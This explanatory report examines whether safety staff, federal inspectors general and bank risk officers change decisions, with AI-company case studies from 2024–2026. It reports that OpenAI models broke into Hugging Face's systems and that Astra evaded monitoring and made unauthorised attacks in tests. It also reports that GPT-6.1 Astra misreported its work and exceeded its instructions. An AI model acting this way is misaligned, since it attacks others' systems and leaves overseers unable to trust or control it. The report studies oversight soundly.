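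Anthropic's main case is Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 but did not offer to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix their own software before attackers had similar tools. According to the model's system card (the company's published account of its tests), Anthropic had also delayed wide internal use of an early version for 24 hours while staff checked it for signs of misalignment.

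No written rule forced Anthropic to restrict the model, and according to the system card, the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Two months earlier, Anthropic had weakened that policy by withdrawing a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would carry on, which could leave the world less safe.

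No argument inside Anthropic over Mythos Preview is publicly known, so the decision is weak evidence of whether safety staff could have won one. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to restrict the model. It was expensive to run, a limited release impressed large customers, and an early cyberattack with an Anthropic model would have been a disaster for the company. The precaution was still real, but these motives make it hard to tell what Anthropic would have done if caution had hurt its business. In June it released a safer version more widely, which Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, described to Axios as "deliberately more conservative".

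### OpenAI's delay of Astra

OpenAI's treatment of Astra in August 2026 is the best-documented case of restraint. The company made two separate decisions, for different reasons.

The first case followed the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring.

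Outsiders were already pressing OpenAI to do more. On 25 July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts thought the models involved had reached the "Critical" level of OpenAI's framework, at which the company had promised to halt development. OpenAI did not say whether it agreed. It had interpreted the framework narrowly before, in February, when critics accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said this model had not shown.

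The second decision came from tests of Astra, a newer model not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company concluded the previous night that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. On 18 August it said that its largest planned training run was also on hold.

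The restrictions did not last long. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Selected organisations got access first, and paying customers soon afterwards. The most advanced hacking abilities stayed limited to a small group of testers.

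Safety staff clearly influenced this outcome, because their evaluations led to the stricter controls. They could also point to a framework with a Critical level that OpenAI had published in 2023, long before anyone had a launch date for Astra to defend. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI safety researcher, wrote of being proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*). No public document shows whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the delay, whether Altman resisted it or whether the board committee intervened.

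Other pressures also favored the delay. The Axios article *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites a source who said the Hugging Face break-in had changed how the AI companies thought about building larger models safely. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had just lost several senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. If so, safety-minded employees had some influence because OpenAI needed to keep them. The government seems to have mattered less, since a White House official said OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily.

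The timing suggests that the incident mattered more than the framework in the first decision, since OpenAI paused training before it had found that any model might be Critical. The framework mattered more in the second decision, because Astra had caused no incident and the new evidence came from tests.

OpenAI acknowledged that this restraint caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of the amount it monitored. The company also gave staff a new power to pause internal use. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff therefore no longer have to prove that something is dangerous before they stop it.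 OpenAI has not published how often they have paused anything.

OpenAI also released Astra with a known weakness. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI called this decline serious, but monitoring was one of the safeguards it had relied on to justify the release. Someone must have decided the remaining protection was good enough. OpenAI has not said whether anyone on the safety staff disagreed.

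The delay also could fix only the problems that OpenAI's tests detected. In one set of tests designed to elicit attacks on systems outside the model's task, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that on 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

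### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day the institute published its results, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI confirmed this, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model improved on its predecessor in some respects but was more deceptive about what it had and had not done, and went beyond its instructions without asking. Gangwar (2026) adds in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing.

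This looks more like a decision led by safety staff than any other case here. Researchers found the problem before release, no customer had complained, and Jain, who defended the decision in public, ran the safety team. That does not prove Jain made the decision, and OpenAI has not said who did. The company cited an internal "bar" for alignment, whose exact level outsiders cannot check, rather than one of the framework's thresholds. Applying such a bar fits OpenAI's promise after the flattery episode to let bad behaviour block a launch, though nothing public shows that anyone relied on that promise.

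The evidence is mixed on whether cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra went against OpenAI's commercial interests. The announcement came on the eve of the company's annual developer conference, an awkward time to cancel a product. Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic and that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which counts against the theory that the cancellation was a publicity stunt. But OpenAI still had new products to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before. The defects would also have annoyed customers, since a business that gives an agent access to its email does not want it to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) also quotes Jain on the opposite risk, that a model too careful about staying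 within its task can become lazy when the work gets difficult.

News organisations disagreed about whether this was a cancellation. CBS News wrote that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model, while the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. Later events support both descriptions. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but it said it would keep using the same underlying model for later versions, and GPT-6.2 followed within about two months. If OpenAI corrected the behaviour in that time, its safety staff achieved what they wanted, but outsiders would need results from the same tests on both versions to know whether it did.

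One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased system that OpenAI never publicly named and has since deactivated (Fortune, 2026). This may be a more complete stop, but it is unknown whether OpenAI ever planned to release the model.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who raised the concern | Their power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Nobody beforehand, as far as is known | The safety board was supposed to give approval | Microsoft ran the test without approval |
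| Dismissal of Altman, 2023 | Four directors | Legal power to dismiss | Reversed within five days |
| Superalignment's computing power, 2023–24 | The team's leaders | Could request resources | Reportedly 1–2%, against a promise of 20% |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Safety testers | Advice | Launched on the planned date |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Expert testers | Advice | Launched, then withdrawn after complaints |
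| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Altman, in public | Final decision | Delayed by less than four weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Restricted; safer version released two months later |
| Astra, 2026 | Staff who evaluated the model | Findings that triggered a written rule | Partly paused; released after 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Researchers and the head of safety systems | Not public | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 followed within about two months |

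Delays and limits outnumber cancellations, and even the one clear cancellation was followed by a successor within about two months. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's board committee had twice formally requested a delay, which also suggests that delays are more common, although one of those requests may have concerned a model already in the table. Safety staff can win a delay more easily than a cancellation because executives give up much less. A delay can also be enough to make a release safe if the staff use the time to fix the problem.

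Most cases of restraint involved a written threshold, a public incident or both. Astra had both. GPT-6.1 fell short of an internal standard while OpenAI was under scrutiny for earlier incidents. Mythos Preview is the main exception, since Anthropic said its policy did not require the restriction. A threshold probably helps because it settles part of the argument in advance. The testers who disliked the 2025 update had to persuade executives to give an unmeasured feeling more weight than good trial results, while the staff who evaluated Astra could point to a rule the company had already published.

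But written rules did not always restrain companies. Microsoft skipped a required approval in India, OpenAI interpreted its framework narrowly for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. It is also hard to tell whether thresholds or the Hugging Face break-in led to OpenAI's two decisions in 2026, because the break-in came shortly before both. Without it, OpenAI might have applied the same framework to Astra much more leniently.

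These cases are too few and too selectively reported to show how often safety staff prevail. Companies themselves announced nearly all the cases of restraint, and they had reason to, because governments were considering new rules and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. Most cases in which safety staff were overruled became public through former employees, leaks and a lawsuit. OpenAI may dominate the list because it has had more of all three, not because it behaves worse than Google, Meta or xAI. The list also omits problems that engineers fixed quietly.

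The individual cases are more reliable than any ratio of cases where safety concerns changed a release to cases where they were overruled. Microsoft's confirmation of the India test and OpenAI's admission about the 2025 update each went against the company's own interest. The dates of Astra's delay are easy to check, but the reasons for it are not.

There is more reason to doubt the apparent improvement since mid-2025, because companies announce restraint within days, while a bypassed review can stay secret for years. The India test took about a year and a half to become public. If a company skipped a similar review in summer 2026, the public might not hear of it until 2028.

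## Do inspectors general change what agencies do?

Most large US federal agencies have an inspector general, an insider with a legal right to read the agency's records and tell outsiders what is in them. Safety staff at AI companies usually lack this right. Inspectors general audit spending and investigate misconduct, but they cannot order the agency to start or stop anything. They recover a good deal of money and can change how an agency carries out a policy, but there is much less evidence that they make leaders give up a policy. They also depend heavily on Congress, the courts and the press to act on what they find.

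### What the law allows

In the early 1960s, auditors at the Department of Agriculture missed fraudulent payments to a businessman, Billie Sol Estes. The secretary responded by creating an inspector general for the department. A later secretary, Earl Butz, was able to abolish the post because it existed only by a secretary's decision, according to Johnson, Newcomer and Allison in *Balancing Independence and Positive Engagement* (2015). Congress later established such offices by law, first in one department in 1976 and then in twelve through the Inspector General Act of 1978. More than 70 federal inspector general offices now employ over 14,000 people, according to Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman in *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (2026).

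Inspectors general choose what to audit and investigate. They have a legal right to their agency's records and can subpoena documents from outsiders such as contractors. The agency's head may not block an inquiry, with a few exceptions for national security.

They also report to both the agency's head and Congress. Twice a year they send the head a report, which the head must pass to Congress and may comment on but not rewrite. If they find a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, they can write a separate report, known as a seven-day letter, which the head must forward to Congress within seven days. Sherman Funk, a former inspector general, called answering to both "straddling a barbed wire fence", as Laguarda notes in *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight* (2021).

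The president appoints the inspectors general of the largest agencies with the Senate's consent, and can remove them after giving Congress 30 days' notice. In 2022 Congress required the notice to contain "detailed and case-specific reasons", as Law & Crime reported. In many smaller agencies, the agency head appoints the inspector general and can dismiss them.

The Act forbids agencies to give their inspector general responsibility for running programmes. Someone who helps to approve a programme will find it hard to audit it impartially later. Stop authority has the same drawback, which its supporters tend to overlook, because a safety officer who can veto every launch also shares responsibility for every launch that goes ahead. Laguarda sees a similar danger when inspectors general join their agencies in enforcing rules against the public.

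### How they get agencies to act

In 2014 Johnson and colleagues interviewed six inspectors general, 21 of their staff, seven agency leaders and two congressional staff members. None of the six inspectors general had ever sent a seven-day letter. One had drafted a letter during a standoff and spoken informally to contacts in Congress, and the agency then changed its position under congressional pressure. The inspector general needed Congress to apply that pressure, whereas surveillance court judges can refuse a request themselves.

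The interviews also suggest that inspectors general have little say before an agency decides. Four of the six did not attend senior staff meetings, and the other two attended but stayed out of policy discussions. They rely largely on persuasion to get their recommendations carried out. In an earlier survey of the offices by Kathryn Newcomer and George Grob, 48.9% of respondents said good communication with the agency's managers made implementation succeed, the most common answer. But an inspector general who gets on well with managers may start to go easy on them. One told Johnson and colleagues that "the closer you get, the greater the chance you'll be perceived as captured".

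Relations with the inspector general were tense in two of the six agencies, and a leader at one said "IG is a dirty word everywhere in the agency". The researchers approached ten inspectors general and interviewed the six who agreed, so the sample may well leave out agencies where relations were worse.

### Does legal protection produce independence?

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group, surveyed all 64 inspectors general then covered by statute, and 49 responded. Its 2008 report, *Inspectors General*, found that the offices' legal independence often did not extend to their budgets and staff. Thirteen of the offices had six or fewer employees. Some inspectors general needed their agency's approval to spend money they had already received, and several had trouble posting reports on their own web pages without permission. One said the agency's head had retaliated for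 an unwelcome investigation by refusing to promote a senior member of the office. These complaints came from people who wanted more protection, but many were about arrangements that Congress could check. Later that year, Congress passed a law that gave the offices more control over their budgets and legal advice.

Kempf and Cabrera (2019), in *The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General*, tested independence by counting the audits that 54 offices completed and the investigations they closed in each half-year from April 2005 to September 2015. Output varied with who was president and with how close the office was to the president, although it should not have depended on who held political power if the legal safeguards worked fully. Offices whose heads the president appointed and the Senate confirmed also produced more than those whose heads the agency chose.

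The second result fits the idea that inspectors general work harder when the agency's head did not appoint them. But it also compares different kinds of agency, since presidents appoint inspectors general mainly at the big ones. Kempf and Cabrera found no evidence that politicians were directing the offices' work. Their measure could not have captured much of what matters here, because it weights an audit of travel claims the same as an audit of a weapons programme.

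Hudak and Wallack (2016) measured financial returns instead. Their Brookings Institution study, *Political appointees as barriers to government efficiency and effectiveness*, divided what each inspector general's office recovered or saved in a year by its budget, then averaged the results for 2004 to 2014. Nearly every office recovered or saved more than it cost. The Social Security Administration's inspector general returned $39.80 per dollar of budget, the Justice Department's $1.60 and the Department of Homeland Security's 80 cents.

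Hudak and Wallack then found that returns were lower in agencies with more political appointees. They expected appointees to have more influence over small offices, but in their first test the correlation between returns and the number of Senate-confirmed appointees was weaker in small offices (−0.22) than in large ones (−0.40). When they measured an office's size relative to its agency, the association was more than four times as strong in the understaffed offices.

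That second measure is arguably better, since 200 auditors are plenty for a small agency and very few for the Pentagon. But the study reports simple correlations, and a result that reverses with the definition of "small" is fragile. Agencies also differ in how much money there is to recover. The Social Security Administration has few political appointees and pays out enormous sums in benefits, some of them to the wrong people. The State Department has many appointees but pays far less in benefits, so its inspector general would probably recover less even if every appointee cooperated.

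### Why savings and adopted recommendations are weak measures

Federal inspectors general together reported about $71.1 billion in "monetary accomplishments" for fiscal year 2024. Such totals include money that agencies could put "to better use", an estimate of what they would save if they followed the auditors' advice. Hudak and Wallack note that offices may report an audit's value when they make the recommendation, when managers agree to it or when the money comes in. Suppose an auditor recommends cancelling $100 million of contracts, managers agree to cancel $60 million, and the agency saves $10 million. The office could honestly report any of these figures, but only the $10 million measures actual savings.

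Even money recovered is weak evidence that an agency changed its decisions, because a department can recover an overpayment and keep running the programme exactly as before. Judging inspectors general by money recovered also ranks some of their most important work lowest. *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, an article in Executive Functions, a newsletter about presidential power, counts as important the Justice Department inspector general's reports on national security letters, which let the FBI demand records without a judge's approval. There was hardly any money to recover in those reports.

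Official adoption rates have a similar problem. Inspectors general have no consistent government-wide rate. The nearest equivalent comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. In most recent years it has reported that agencies implemented between 70% and 80% of its recommendations within four years. But this rate counts a recommendation to update a training manual the same as one to end a programme, and auditors can raise it by recommending things the agency was going to do anyway. In 2013 a House committee counted nearly 17,000 recommendations from inspectors general that agencies had not yet carried out, but that total doesn't show how many were important.

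### The CIA's interrogation programme

The CIA's inspector general works under a separate 1989 law, which also provides for dual reporting. In January 2003, Inspector General John Helgerson began to review the agency's secret programme for detaining and interrogating terrorism suspects. A prisoner had died in CIA custody two months earlier. The agency's head of operations had asked Helgerson's office to investigate unauthorised treatment of another prisoner, and some employees had told the office they were worried about human rights violations.

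Helgerson's staff conducted more than 100 interviews, read over 38,000 pages of documents and watched videotapes of interrogations. In a classified report dated 7 May 2004, they found that interrogators had waterboarded one prisoner at least 83 times and another 183 times, using a technique that differed from the one Justice Department lawyers had approved. An interrogator had also threatened a prisoner with a handgun and a power drill without authorisation. Helgerson concluded that the programme had produced useful intelligence, but that it was hard to tell whether the harsh techniques were responsible.

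The report had an effect within weeks. Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department office that had approved the techniques, read it and advised the CIA on 27 May to keep waterboarding suspended while the lawyers looked into the discrepancies. On 4 June George Tenet, the CIA's director, formally suspended all the harsh techniques. New Justice Department opinions in 2005 cited the report and allowed waterboarding of any one prisoner on at most five days in a single 30-day period. This is close to a documented reversal, but the report may not have been the only cause, because photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib had appeared just before it and given officials another reason to be nervous.

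But the programme survived the review. The CIA used harsh techniques on another prisoner in August 2004, about two months after Tenet suspended them, and the 2005 opinions again found waterboarding lawful. The agency kept using some of the techniques until 2007, and the programme ended only when President Obama banned it in January 2009. The review also deterred little while it was under way. Interrogators waterboarded one prisoner 183 times in March 2003, two months after Helgerson started the review.

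An agency can adopt an inspector general's recommendation without learning much from it, and the adoption could still count as a success for the inspector general. The CIA's inspector general had asked for a review of how well each interrogation technique worked. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report on the programme, the CIA responded in 2005 by asking two outsiders to assess the programme as a whole. One admitted to lacking the expertise to judge the techniques, relied heavily on information from the programme's own staff, and called the programme a "great success". The other concluded that there was no objective way to answer the question of effectiveness.

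Secrecy weakened the office's main source of influence. The leaders of the congressional intelligence committees received the report in June 2004, but most members could not read it until September 2006. The public saw a reasonably full version only in August 2009, after a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union. The day that version was released, Attorney General Eric Holder ordered a preliminary inquiry into whether interrogators had broken the law. The inquiry ended in 2012 without charges.

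The CIA left Helgerson in his post but made his office's work harder. In November 2005 agency officials destroyed the videotapes that his staff had watched, so no later investigator could check them. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then the director, ordered an inquiry into the inspector general's office after complaints that its investigations were unfair. Helgerson accepted several changes in early 2008, including an ombudsman to hear complaints about the office. An ombudsman is sensible, since inspectors general can also treat people badly, but it is harder to defend letting the director decide when to investigate the office that scrutinizes him.

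So the inspector general changed the conditions under which the CIA used the techniques and led it to stop using them for about two months. The White House still decided whether to have such a programme.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general. According to Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, a summary of the court case that followed, they received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings. Eichenthal and colleagues give the total as both 17 and 18. The count is unclear partly because, as Lawfare reported, the White House also tried to remove the Treasury's inspector general when that post was vacant. In February, Trump dismissed the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development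 a day after a report on the damage done by freezing the agency's funds.

Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law by giving Congress neither notice nor reasons, but she refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that the president could give notice and remove them again 30 days later, and that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). She then paused the case to await a Supreme Court decision on whether the president could dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause. In June 2026 the Court ruled that he could, except at the Federal Reserve (Viviani, *Supreme Court upholds Trump's firings of the heads of independent federal agencies*, 2026). In July Reyes set a schedule for deciding what other remedies, such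 as back pay, the inspectors general could claim.

Ronald Reagan dismissed all the inspectors general when he took office in 1981, but brought some back after both parties in Congress objected. In 2025 Congress let Trump's dismissals stand, and in December the Senate confirmed five replacements in a single vote with 92 other nominees. The law requires presidents to choose inspectors general without regard to political affiliation. In August 2026, NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* reported that the new inspectors general included a former Republican congressman and former political appointees from the agencies they now oversee. Executive Functions judged that the conventional view, that Trump had brought the inspectors general under control, was "largely, but not entirely, correct", and put much of the responsibility on Congress.

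The offices are also doing less. NOTUS found that those in Cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and about a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than usual for those months. *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the average Cabinet office had lost 19% of its staff since the end of 2024. The dismissals don't fully explain this decline. The administration was cutting staff across the government, and *Oversight diminished* (Partnership for Public Service, 2026) had to revise its analysis because government shutdowns had delayed some reports. Vacancies were also common long before 2025. GAO found that 53 of 64 offices had at least one between 2007 and 2016.

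An advocacy group asked for an investigation of Army helicopter flights near the musician Kid Rock's home and at a protest against Trump. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Watchdog Declines to Probe Kid Rock Flights* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's new inspector general replied by letter that the defence secretary had decided not to pursue the matter, and that the inspector general "will not investigate" that decision. The previous inspector general might also have declined, for other reasons. But an office that exists to check the secretary loses much of its purpose if it treats the secretary's decision as final.

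The episode is good evidence that the office's independence depended on other people's willingness to defend it. The 1978 Act remained in force, and the inspectors general kept their legal powers until they lost their jobs. But a president ignored the notice rule, and neither Congress nor the court reversed the removals.

### Should presidents be free to dismiss them?

Eichenthal and colleagues want to make inspectors general much harder to dismiss. They propose fixed terms that don't coincide with the president's, removal only for cause, and protection against punitive budget cuts. They would also have the Senate confirm each inspector general's deputy, who would take over if the post became vacant. One of the three, Lucy Lang, is New York State's inspector general and has both an interest in stronger protection and first-hand knowledge of the job.

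The case against protecting inspectors general from dismissal rests on democratic accountability. Rogers argues in *The executive branch needs an executive* (2026) that voters can remove a president but not an official whom the president cannot dismiss. Rogers is writing about the commissioners who run independent agencies, but the argument extends to inspectors general, who conduct criminal investigations and could abuse that power. They can also be bad at the job, and a rule that protects brave inspectors general would also protect lazy or dishonest ones. A Senate subcommittee found that Charles Edwards, an acting inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security, had altered and delayed reports to suit the department's officials (Hudak and Wallack).

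The accountability argument is weaker for inspectors general than for commissioners. A commissioner can block a merger or write a regulation that the president opposes, while an inspector general can mostly only report information. Voters can also hold a president to account more easily when someone independent checks the president's agencies. Edwards is also an awkward example for the other side, because he was seeking the permanent post at the time and had good reason to please the people he was supposed to check. A president who could remove inspectors general only for cause could still dismiss one who falsified reports.

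It is unclear whether the courts would accept such a rule after the June 2026 decision. Protected budgets and confirmed deputies look like safer reforms, because the president could still dismiss an inspector general but would gain less by doing so.

### What an AI company could copy

An AI company could immediately give an internal auditor most of an inspector general's everyday powers, including access to every test result and server log, a separate budget and the freedom to choose what to investigate. But the next chief executive could take them all away, as Butz did at the Department of Agriculture. Chief compliance officers are in much the same position unless a regulator backs them.

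The auditor would be of limited use for stopping a launch, because Helgerson's review took 16 months and OpenAI held back Astra for 27 days. An auditor would be more useful for internal deployment, where a company may run a system for months and there is time to look. Helgerson's staff were most useful when they compared what interrogators were doing with what the lawyers had approved. An auditor at an AI company could check whether a model has the access limits and monitoring that the safety team assumed when it approved the model's use. An auditor might also have discovered Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India well before a director heard about it by chance.

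Congress's role is harder for an AI company to copy. Congress can hold hearings, change the law and cut an agency's budget, and it has no financial stake in the agency. A company's board can demand answers, but its directors are usually also responsible for the company's commercial success. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general is a partial substitute for congressional oversight, but it protects the safety committee's powers and not the employees who find the problems.

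A company that wanted a real inspector general could sign a contract with an outside body, such as a state attorney general, requiring the company to forward the auditor's serious findings unedited within seven days. A right to notice did not get the inspectors general their jobs back, so the contract should also make any dismissal without notice void and let the auditor keep full access to the company's systems until the notice period ends.

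## Do chief ethics, compliance and risk officers change company decisions?

Many companies have a chief risk, compliance or ethics officer. These officers usually join a decision before the company makes it, so unlike auditors, they have a chance to change it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from banks. Banks whose risk officers had high rank and pay lost less on their worst days, but banks that appointed a risk officer because Congress required it did not become measurably safer.

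### Bank risk officers and losses

A chief risk officer tracks how much a whole bank could lose across its lending, trading and other business. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk departments of 72 large US banks on six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five best-paid executives
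- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

A statistical method set the weight of each fact from the data, so the researchers did not have to decide which mattered most.

Ellul and Yerramilli's main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average bank this was 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher just before the financial crisis had about 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, along with fewer bad loans and better profits. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was about 13% lower, which would cut the average fall from 4.7% to about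 4.1%.

Share prices are only indirect evidence about decisions, and the results for what banks bought are weaker. Banks with stronger risk departments at first seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but the link lost statistical significance once Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted more carefully for bank size. They also found no link with derivatives trading. The lending results are more promising, since banks with stronger departments had fewer bad loans. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite an earlier study in which mortgage lenders had fewer defaults when risk managers received a larger share of the total paid to top executives.

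Their index leaves out whom the risk officer reports to. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied this in up to 372 US banks. In 2007 and 2008, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and returns on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. One plausible reason is that an officer who reports only to the chief executive must go through the chief executive to warn the board about his or her strategy. But the study measured performance in a single crisis, and a bank can do well in a crisis for many reasons besides its reporting lines.

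### When appointing a risk officer goes with more risk

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) followed 157 large US banks from 1995 to 2010. They found that banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to use more of the new, complex derivatives that played a large part in the 2008 crisis. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower defaults.

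Pernell and colleagues propose two mechanisms. In the first, the new officers brought a new goal to the job, which was to maximize risk-adjusted returns (profit relative to the risk taken). They therefore saw unused room for risk as a waste. Suppose a bank allows itself to risk losing $100 million but usually stays around $70 million to be safe. An officer with the older view would protect that $30 million margin, while one who wants better risk-adjusted returns might use derivatives to run the bank at $95 million. In an American Sociological Association press release, Pernell described the reasoning as "this margin for error didn't serve shareholders".

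Outside rules and guidance also shaped the officers' role. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes describes banks pulled between new regulations, which called for the risk department to be a "compliance champion", and corporate governance guidelines, which recommended a "business partner".

The second mechanism is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to do something less responsible afterwards. Before a bank had a risk officer, the managers of its trading desks had to worry about taking too much risk. Once it had one, they could leave that worry to the officer. Even a diligent officer may make the bank less careful, because one person's checks replace the restraint of dozens of managers who know their own trades better. The University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, compared the appointments to making a pyromaniac the fire warden, which is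 unfair to officers whose mere presence made managers less careful.

The researchers inferred licensing from which banks bought derivatives and when, without observing the traders' behavior directly. Pernell said only that the appointments *may* have led managers to become less vigilant. Other explanations are possible. For example, a bank that plans to expand into derivatives has good reason to hire a risk officer first, so the purchases would follow the appointment even if the officer didn't cause them.

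### What happened when Congress required risk officers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created something close to a natural experiment. It required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to add these with banks of similar status that already had them. If the officers and committees reduced risk, it should have fallen further at the banks that added them. The paper also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it, which should differ little apart from the requirement.

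*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarizes the same researchers' later results, for 2005 to 2018. They ran 120 versions of the analysis, using five measures of risk. The requirement was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the versions, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in 83%. The 14% is more than chance alone would usually produce, but the versions share most of their data, so it is weak evidence that the law increased risk. The results as a whole are much better evidence that the law did not greatly reduce risk.

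The result is stronger for committees than for officers, because too few banks were close to the $50 billion line to make the second comparison there. The law also required risk officers to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, which is close to the arrangement that did well in Aebi and colleagues' study. But Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public filings whether officers actually reported to both. The 2019 version of their paper also found that bank risk fell after the law passed, but other parts of Dodd-Frank, such as stress tests and limits on trading, may have contributed, and so may the end of the crisis.

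| Study | Banks | What differed between them | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 large US banks, 1995–2010 | Rank, pay and board oversight of the risk department | Share price falls on the worst days | Smaller falls with stronger departments |
| Aebi and colleagues | Up to 372 US banks, 2007–08 | Whether the risk officer reported to the board | Share returns and return on equity | Better with a report to the board |
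| Pernell and colleagues | 157 large US banks, 1995–2010 | Whether the bank had appointed a risk officer | Use of new derivatives | Higher after an appointment |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | US banks with over $3 billion in assets, 2005–18 | Whether the law forced the bank to add an officer or committee | Five measures of risk | No consistent effect |

### Why the bank studies disagree

The studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measure different things. Derivatives can reduce or increase a bank's risk, so a bank with a strong risk officer could hold more of them and still lose less on its worst days.

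The studies also examine different things about the officer. Pernell and colleagues, like the Dodd-Frank study, looked mainly at whether a bank had one, while Ellul and Yerramilli looked at how important the officer was within the bank. By 2008 every bank in their sample had a risk officer or someone in a similar role, so having one cannot explain why some banks came through the crisis better than others. But even in 2009, the officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of the banks.

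Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan Chase had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee when its traders in London lost $6 billion in 2012. A Senate inquiry later found that the traders' unit had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in four months, and that a new model had roughly halved the risk it reported. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, according to Banking Dive. But it had one in 2021, while it was buying many of the bonds that later sank it, so its failure is not a clear example of what happens without one.

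Selection is another problem, because cautious banks may be the ones that appoint powerful risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence of this. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk departments than other banks over the next decade and did not strengthen them any faster, which suggests that their carelessness persisted.

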